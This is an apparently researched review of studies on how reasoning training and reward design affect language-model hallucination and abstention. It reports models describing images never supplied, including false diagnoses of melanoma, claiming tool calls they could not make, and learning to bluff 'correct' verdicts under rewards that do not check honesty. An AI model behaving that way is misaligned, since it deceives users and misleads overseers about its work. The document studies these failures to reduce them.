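Tsvilodub and colleagues analyzed responses from 83 people, who recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. Their task was easier in one respect because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more when they should have abstained.

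The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalizes this extra text. If a chain of thought has $n$ sentences and first identifies missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. Abstention improved by roughly 15 to 18 points, depending on which of the paper's two averages one uses, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three. But a simpler reward without the penalty also improved abstention and cost about two points of accuracy. Practice on unanswerable questions may therefore matter more than shorter reasoning.

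### Missing images

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it couldn't complete a task because its tools were broken or important content had been removed from the request. Earlier models would invent an answer when a user asked about an image that wasn't there.

To test the result, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It rated 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. On AbstentionBench, a broader test, recall rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. That is a drop of about a sixth in the failure rate, compared with about nine tenths on the missing charts, and gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions that called for it. The gains probably differ because the chart test closely resembles the training, while AbstentionBench includes many other kinds of unanswerable question. OpenAI gives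 no results on either test for a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

The improvement on missing charts didn't last. In its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports that the failure rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI explains that some prompts had strict format rules, such as "output only an integer", and that the newer model followed these rules instead of abstaining. With more lenient rules, the rate still rose from 34.1% to 54%, so the format explains only part of the increase. On real ChatGPT traffic, however, OpenAI's monitors found that deception of all kinds fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models.

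OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related weakness in health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, which made its answers more precise when the user had given enough information but weaker when some might be missing.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested missing images more widely, with questions from 20 categories, including medicine and everyday pictures. Models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, the rate for most models was 90–100%. If GPT-5 was near the average, its training on missing content didn't carry over well from charts to other images.

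When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they hadn't supplied, it reported diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload could get such a diagnosis without being told that the model hadn't received the photo.

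Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage" rather than a hallucination, because the model invents the input instead of adding details to a real one. The distinction may help explain the failure, but a description of an X-ray that nobody supplied is still a false statement presented as fact.

### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions whose premises sound plausible but make no sense. The questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, describes the results.

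o3 clearly pushed back on 26% of the questions and GPT-4o on 12%, so here the reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning predecessor. GPT-5.4 reached 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 91%, more than double the 43% of the older Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, but a lead this large is unlikely to come from one favorable grader.

Arena also reports that longer reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic. Its chart shows only models that got worse, so the typical effect is hard to judge. The large gap between developers suggests that how a company trains its models matters more on this test than whether they reason.

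### Is answering a repaired question a hallucination?

Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question doesn't include the dog's weight. A model could ask for it, or answer that a 20 kg dog would need 100 mg. It could also assume 20 kg without saying so and answer "100 mg", which would be four times the prescribed dose for a 5 kg dog.

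*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) treats asking, giving a conditional answer and abstaining as acceptable responses, and trains models to prefer them to making up a value. This seems right, because an answer that states its assumption lets the owner check it, so it isn't a hallucination, and it's often more useful than "I don't know". If the model doesn't state its assumption, it makes the kind of error that *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes as answering a question the user didn't ask. The calculation may be correct for the assumed value, but the model presents the result as the dose for this dog.

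People silently repair flawed questions all the time, which is a reason not to count every silent repair as a hallucination. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name the prime minister of their own country. One of Song and colleagues' examples of unanswerable problems mentions the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15 and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" A sensible reader would take this as clumsy wording and answer 22.5 degrees, but the scoring would count that as a failure to refuse. Whether a silent repair is acceptable depends on how obvious the intended question is and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

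The tests differ in which responses they accept. A conditional answer could count as abstention on AbstentionBench, which accepts caveats, but would fail Song and colleagues' test unless the box contained "I don't know". On BullshitBench it might count as partial recognition. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by grading separately whether a response detects the missing condition and whether it abstains.

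Sensible repairs could therefore explain some of the apparent decline in reasoning models, which may be better at working out what a user probably meant, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. In three of AbstentionBench's four mathematics and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the whole setup of each problem, which usually leaves too little information to reconstruct it. The reasoning models still did worse on the four sets overall.

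## Experiments that vary the training

Most comparisons so far use finished models that differ from their baselines in several ways. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one model in different ways and give the copies the same test. If everything else stays fixed, any difference too large to be chance comes from the training.

These experiments can help decide between two explanations for the bad results of models like R1 and o3. One is that learning to reason makes a model hallucinate more, whatever behavior is rewarded. The other is that hallucination rises only because the usual rewards, for correct mathematics and working code, don't depend on whether factual claims are true. Song and colleagues' work on unanswerable mathematics already favors the second explanation, since refusals vanished under one reward and rose under another. But that work tested refusals, and most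 people who worry about hallucination are worried about false statements.

### R1 and QwQ on long answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives before training their own reasoning model. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and they first released the paper in 2025. They used six sets of prompts that call for long answers, including requests for biographies and questions like those people send to chatbots. A grader called VeriScore extracted the checkable claims from each answer and checked whether Google search results supported them.

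| Model | Reasoning model? | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | no | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |

On average, R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's, and QwQ's was 13 points higher than Qwen's. Both reasoning models did worse on all six sets.

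QwQ's results partly fit OpenAI's "more claims" explanation for o3. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests that QwQ added roughly 20 unsupported claims per answer but only five supported ones. R1's results don't fit the explanation, because R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 on every set of prompts. The same rough calculation suggests that R1 made about as many claims in total as V3, or slightly more, and that more of them were unsupported.

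These are errors per claim under a strict grader, so the levels mean little outside this table. VeriScore found no support for 60% of V3's claims in biographies, while OpenAI's grader marked 5.6% of GPT-4o's as wrong. The two models surely aren't that different. VeriScore probably rejects many true claims because a quick search doesn't confirm them.

This part of the paper is also a comparison of finished models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspected that the problem came from rewards aimed at mathematics and code, and their training run tests part of that idea.

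### Meta's reward

They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. First they had it write ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts, with reasoning before the answer, and fine-tuned it on the most precise response to each. Then they applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts, using a version of the group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the search supports $F$ of them, the reward is

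$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w,$$

where $w$ is 1 if a model grader prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of the last two terms. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. On its own, it could reward a model for saying very little, so the second term rewards supported claims, with each additional claim adding less. But that term can also reward irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to penalize such padding.

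The researchers trained versions with different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
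| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The fourth row gives the main result. The hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points, and answers contained 23% more supported claims. The number of unsupported claims per answer halved, so the model didn't lower its rate just by padding answers with safe facts.

The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main model was trained with the weight on detail set to zero. The detail term is meant to stop answers from collapsing into short ones, which didn't happen in these runs. Even rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims. The relevance term mattered more, because without it GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers.

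This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to reason always makes a model hallucinate more, because the model learned to write a chain of thought and its hallucination rate fell well below that of the model it started from. But the experiment doesn't show that thinking helped, because it didn't include another copy trained with the same reward to answer directly. It also didn't include a copy trained on mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the usual reward would have made this model hallucinate more.

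### Other rewards for long answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained copies of two Qwen3 reasoning models with different rewards. One reward was a model grader's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and another was VeriScore. The researchers' own, simpler reward was 1 if a grader found nothing in the response that contradicted the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" received the same reward as a correct answer.

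The table gives the hallucination rate, which is the percentage of claims that are wrong in long answers and the percentage of questions answered wrongly in short answers. For short answers, the model was invited to abstain.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, long | Qwen3-8B, short | Qwen3-4B, long | Qwen3-4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
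| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Rewarding general quality slightly raised hallucination in long answers and slightly lowered it in short ones. Both factual rewards lowered it substantially. This difference supports the view that the choice of reward affects hallucination, although the harm from ignoring factual accuracy was small here compared with the benefit of rewarding it. Li and Ng's work, which rewards reasoning steps that the evidence supports, also supports this view.

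The gains from the contradiction reward came mostly from the model leaving out incorrect claims. In biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had become better at choosing what to say without learning or forgetting facts.

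Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward that pushes in the opposite direction. For each question, they drew up a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with a reward only for covering those points, and another with a reward only for having no unsupported sentences. Before training, 21% of the model's answers had no unsupported sentences. The share rose to 41% with the factual reward and fell to 10% with the checklist reward. For a model distilled from R1, the share rose from 21% to 51% with the factual reward and fell to 15% with the checklist reward.

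This result is weaker evidence that a reward for content causes hallucination than it first appears, because the measure fails a whole answer for a single bad sentence. With the checklist reward, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 16 claims to 36. If each claim had the same independent chance of support, high enough for 21% of 16-claim answers to pass, only about 3% of 36-claim answers would pass. The actual figure was 10%, so there's no sign that individual claims became less reliable. The model seems to have made more errors per answer mainly because it made more claims. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a milder case, in which answers got much longer after a checklist reward was applied and the failure rate on checklist items about avoiding hallucination rose by about 2%.

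### When guessing costs nothing

A reward for factual accuracy can increase the number of false answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two chat models on factual questions with two rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward was the same except that abstaining scored 0. The table gives average results on four sets of questions, which the models answered without retrieved documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

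| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 73% |
| with binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 71% |
| with ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 62% |
| with binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 63% |
| with ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 40% |

The binary reward made both models more accurate, but they also gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Wrong answers increased because the models stopped abstaining, much as o3 attempted nearly every SimpleQA question. The share of attempted answers that were wrong hardly changed.

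The arithmetic of the rewards explains this. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average. Abstaining earns −1 under the binary reward, so guessing is never worse, but abstaining earns 0 under the ternary reward, so guessing is better only when $p$ is above one half. The second explanation therefore needs correcting, because rewarding correct facts isn't enough to prevent more hallucination if a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining.

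When the models could read retrieved documents, the binary reward lowered Llama's rate of wrong answers from 54% to 48% but raised Qwen's from 47% to 50%. A model that always answers is more likely to be right when it can read the evidence. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers to below 20% for both models.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked for the point at which a reward starts to teach bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short program is correct. It can say "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. Or it can say "correct", which earns a payment $b$ without any check. If a confirmed bug pays $r$ and the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, honesty on buggy programs should survive when

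$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

For example, when $r$ is 1, a model that succeeds three times in four gets an average reward of 0.75 for an honest attempt, so bluffing is the better strategy only if its reward is higher than that. Across seven setups, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Runs well below the threshold did end that way, but some just below it recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts. In one logic task, a classifier could still identify the right verdict from the internal state of a model that had learned to bluff, so the bluffing wasn't caused by ignorance.

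These tasks involve logic, code and school mathematics rather than facts about the world, but the results show that the same algorithm can make the same small model more or less honest, depending on the reward.

### Invented tools

The main evidence that reasoning itself does harm comes from tests of tool use. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model could fulfill only with one of 296 software tools, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one version of the test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers.

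The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require tools. One copy had to think before each tool call, while another called tools directly. Both had the same data and reward. The hallucination rates rose during training. The table shows the final rates and the effects of two attempted fixes.

| Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
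|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| with training on preferred responses | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Telling the thinking model not to use tools it didn't have made almost no difference. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses helped much more, but the model lost nearly half of what it had gained on the tool tasks. It still invented tools more often than it had before any of this training.

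The comparison between training with and without thinking is the best evidence in this literature for the first explanation, because both used the same reward. One weakness is that the copy trained without thinking also learned much less, gaining 0.06 on the tool tasks compared with 0.23 for the thinking copy. If hallucination rose in proportion to the gain on those tasks, the difference in learning would account for about 25 of the thinking model's 55-point rise in the test without tools. The rest could be an effect of thinking.

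The reward may also have encouraged the behavior. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so the model was never rewarded for saying that a tool was missing. To check whether practice with tools alone explained the rise in hallucination, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that involve no tools. Hallucination still rose in both tests, so tool practice can't be the whole cause. They plot this result as a curve but don't give final figures in the text, so it is hard to compare with the others. The GSM8K problems also all have answers, so this training didn't reward declining to answer either.

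The paper compares pairs of finished models, and the reasoning version did worse in every pair. In the test without tools, the rate was 10.8% for V3 and 17.6% for R1. For Kimi K2, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was 1.0% for the non-reasoning version and 4.4% for the reasoning version. For Qwen3-8B, it was 4.1% with thinking off and 5.4% with thinking on, a difference of about four responses. The increases in large models were mostly much smaller than the one in the training experiment, although the rate for one small Qwen3 model rose from 3.4% to 29.4%.

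An invented tool call sometimes includes a false fact. When asked to use a tool to look up a restaurant, the starting model claimed to have done so and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. But the grader also counts a response that only tries to call a missing tool. In a working system, that call would return an error, and the user might never see a false statement. The paper doesn't separate these two kinds of response, so its results are closer to the tests with unanswerable questions than to SimpleQA. They suggest that reasoning training can make a model continue when it should stop, but they can't show how much it changes the error rate on questions the model could answer.

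### Using direct answers as a check on thinking

Another approach keeps the thinking and tries to correct the cases where it does harm. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* found that thinking overturned some of Qwen3's correct answers, and its training method targets those cases:

1. Ask the model each TriviaQA training question six times with thinking on and six times with it off. Keep only questions on which one mode does clearly better, which leaves about 5,700.
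2. During training, sample eight responses to each question, six with thinking and two without.
3. Score each response +1 if it matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't, with a small bonus for correct formatting.
4. Compare all eight scores in one group, and make the better responses more likely.

The mixing matters because reinforcement learning of this kind learns only from differences within a group. Suppose all the thinking responses to a question are wrong. In a group made up entirely of thinking responses, every score is −1 and the model learns nothing. If two direct answers in the group are right, the average becomes −0.5. The thinking responses are now below average and become less likely. More generally, with rewards averaging $\mu_T$ for thinking and $\mu_N$ for direct answers, a thinking response with reward $r$ is compared with the group average as follows:

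$$r-\mu_{\text{group}} = (r-\mu_T) + 0.25\,(\mu_T-\mu_N).$$

The last term raises the score of thinking where it helps and lowers it where it hurts.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of factual questions.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Original, thinking on | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary training, thinking on | 23.3% | 27.9% |
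| Mixed training | 25.5% | 29.6% |

Mixed training added 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions added half a point or less. The gain seems to require both mixed training and the selected questions, because mixed training on randomly chosen questions left Qwen3-4B's average almost unchanged. In tests on three sets of questions, mixed training also reduced the share of correct direct answers that thinking overturned, while ordinary training barely affected it.

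The Maryland team measured accuracy, although its paper's title claims a reduction in hallucination. The team's reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, like the binary reward in *TruthRL*, which nearly eliminated abstention. The new models could therefore be giving more right answers and more wrong ones by abstaining less. The grader labeled abstentions separately, so publishing those counts would show whether they are. Both starting models could already reason, so the experiment shows how to improve a reasoning model but not how learning to reason affected it.

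### Model size, graders and repeats

Nearly all these experiments trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models know fewer facts, so rewarding caution can remove more errors and rewarding guessing can produce more wrong answers. Reinforcement learning alone was associated with worse recall in Yao and colleagues' small models but not in the much larger R1-Zero. The largest models might well show effects in the same direction, but probably not of the same size.

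A model can also learn to score well with its grader without becoming more accurate. The Maryland team used Qwen3-32B both to reward answers and to test them. This matters less for short answers, because the grader only compares each one with a reference. Long answers have no reference, so the grader's mistakes in finding or judging evidence matter more. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but both graders followed the VeriScore method, and no people checked the results. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested with a separate method based on GPT-4.1 and still found that training with the VeriScore reward greatly reduced hallucination. That makes it less likely that Meta's gain was just an artifact of its grader.

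Their results on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, also match Meta's warning about relevance. Training with the VeriScore reward, which apparently had no relevance term, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the contradiction reward left it almost unchanged.

Another partial repeat was less encouraging. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a VeriScore reward and measured a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. The score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model Meta had used, and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by less than a point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The smaller Qwen3 models may have become more precise but said less, which would leave the combined score about the same. Or the reward may work better on a model that hasn't had extensive reasoning training.

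Chance differences between training runs can also affect the results. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's setups, three copies trained the same way gave the honest verdict between 20% and 47% of the time. Those runs were close to the threshold, where small differences matter most, but the spread is still a reason not to read much into a change of one or two points from a single run. The drops of 20 points or more under factual rewards are much less likely to be due to chance.

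*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that reports of such training should track abstention, because training can turn abstentions into confident answers while accuracy rises. That measurement is missing for the most common kind of reasoning training. None of these experiments involved training a model on mathematics alone and then counting the false claims in its answers to ordinary factual questions. Yao and colleagues came closest with the mathematics model DeepMath-Zero, but they published only its accuracy.

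## Independent benchmarks of reasoning models since late 2025

By the end of 2025 nearly every leading model could reason, so comparisons like the one between o1 and GPT-4o became harder. Independent benchmarks from this period still provide two ways to test whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more. If it does, reasoning models from different companies should all tend to have high hallucination rates, and the same model should hallucinate more with thinking on than off.

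### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, is a closed-book test of specialist knowledge. An automated agent running on GPT-5 drew the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A model that answers 28.0 is wrong, one that answers 25 is partly correct, and one that says it would need to look it up has abstained.

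Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. As with SimpleQA, this filter may disadvantage the models used for it. They also acknowledge that having GPT-5 write the questions could favor OpenAI's models.

Their grading is probably more lenient toward hedging than SimpleQA's. In one of the examples they give the grader, a model says it doesn't know who came up with a thought experiment about fake barns, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention, even though one of the names is wrong.

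The main score is an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Scores run from −100 to 100. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Any two of these three figures are enough to work out what share of questions a model got right and wrong, and the missing figures in the table were calculated this way. The 2025 rows come from Jackson and colleagues' paper. The spring 2026 rows combine their results page with figures collected by CodingFleet, a website that offers access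 to many AI models. The autumn rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test whose scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. All figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Date and version | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Errors when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, v1 | GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
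| | Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| Spring 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Autumn 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

All of these models can reason before they answer, though the two Claude models from 2025 may have run with thinking off.

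A model can be among the most accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy at launch, getting 39 of every 100 questions right, but it answered 49 of the other 61 wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 right but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

The rate can also make a model look worse than it is. On the same version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 Haiku both gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini's rate is nearly twice as high only because it answered 39 more questions per 100 correctly.

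In the autumn figures, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index score. Out of 100 questions, Fable got about 68 right and 22 wrong, while Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. With a deduction of $p$ points for each wrong answer, they tie when $68 - 22p = 59 - 5p$, or $p \approx 0.5$. The index deducts one point, which puts Carbon eight points ahead. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a future version could deduct only half a point, which would leave the models about level.

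### How much reasoning models differ

The first results seemed to continue the pattern from earlier in 2025. At launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models but tended to guess instead of abstaining. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 non-reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest. It scored higher on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer and larger reasoning model.

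By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate on the results page, at 17%. GPT-5.5 was at 86%. A blog post quoted on Hacker News that summer reported a similar range, from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 36% and Claude Fable 5 at 48%.

These numbers are secondhand. The post's 86% for GPT-5.5 is consistent with Artificial Analysis' own index and accuracy figures, but its 48% for Fable 5 is harder to reconcile. In September, Jackson and colleagues' page listed Fable 5 with 65% accuracy. With a 48% hallucination rate, its index would be 48, but the highest index on the page was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The 48% probably came from a different setting or an earlier run.

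Two Google models with about equal knowledge make an especially informative comparison. Gemini 3 Pro led the index when it came out, mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It almost never abstained. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about the same share of questions right but gave a little over half as many wrong answers. Both are reasoning models, so the difference must come from something other than whether a model reasons. Anthropic made a similar change between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gain of 12 index points, due more to fewer hallucinations than to better accuracy.

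Version 1.1, released in October, has 3,000 questions and omits ones that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate on it, 4%. Argon must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, because it isn't in the index's top three and third place is 46. It answers only about 2% to 4% incorrectly and abstains on most of the rest. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate on the same test is about 69%, so reasoning models now span most of the possible range.

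Memorized questions are unlikely to explain this spread. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average index differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets.

However, a model can get a low rate by abstaining often. In September, the lowest rate on the older version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know much specialist material, so it must have abstained on nearly every question.

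### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time, without web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations in which models must cite their sources. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic accused of assault had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must say whether a witness can testify about that statement. A programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking method.

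After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, which gives three answers per conversation. The judge, GPT-5-mini, takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the source each one cites and reads the full text if necessary. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks at the whole response and fails it for any invented package, import or function, such as the plausible-sounding `pandas.read_jsonl`.

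In HalluHard, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, so the hallucination rate is not the share of statements that are false. Without web search, a model has to recall both the fact and its exact source, which helps explain the high rates.

To check the judge, two postgraduate students labeled about 120 claims from research answers. The judge agreed with their consensus 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on the second question 92.5% of the time. That's decent agreement, but all the claims came from ten responses in a single field.

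The table gives hallucination rates in percent. For programming, they are shares of responses, and for the other fields they are shares of claims.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking off | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, thinking on | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
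| GPT-5.2, thinking and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Thinking lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate in all four fields and GPT-5.2's in three. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 on legal, research and medical questions, and made it do worse on programming. Fan and colleagues suggest that only "effective" thinking helps. This explains little, because the main evidence that DeepSeek's thinking was ineffective is that it didn't help.

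Web search helped more than thinking did. It cut GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% and Opus 4.5's from 60.0% to 30.2%. Most of the remaining errors concerned what a source said rather than whether it existed. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking cited a source that could not be verified for 28% of its claims without search and 6% with it. Even with search, the cited sources didn't support 52% of its claims, compared with 30% for Opus 4.5.

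GPT-5.2 struggled partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Claude's lower rate may therefore be due to easier sources as well as more careful reading.

#### Different amounts of thinking

Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort only on legal questions. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of the improvement came from the step from no thinking to low effort, as in the SimpleQA experiments by Zhao, Hooi and Ng. In those experiments, further thinking often raised the share of wrong answers again, whereas GPT-5.2 did best on the legal questions at high effort.

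Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort settings. It cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, so its high-effort answers probably contained more unsupported claims in total, even at a similar rate. Fan and colleagues judged at most five claims per answer, so their figures don't measure the size of that increase.

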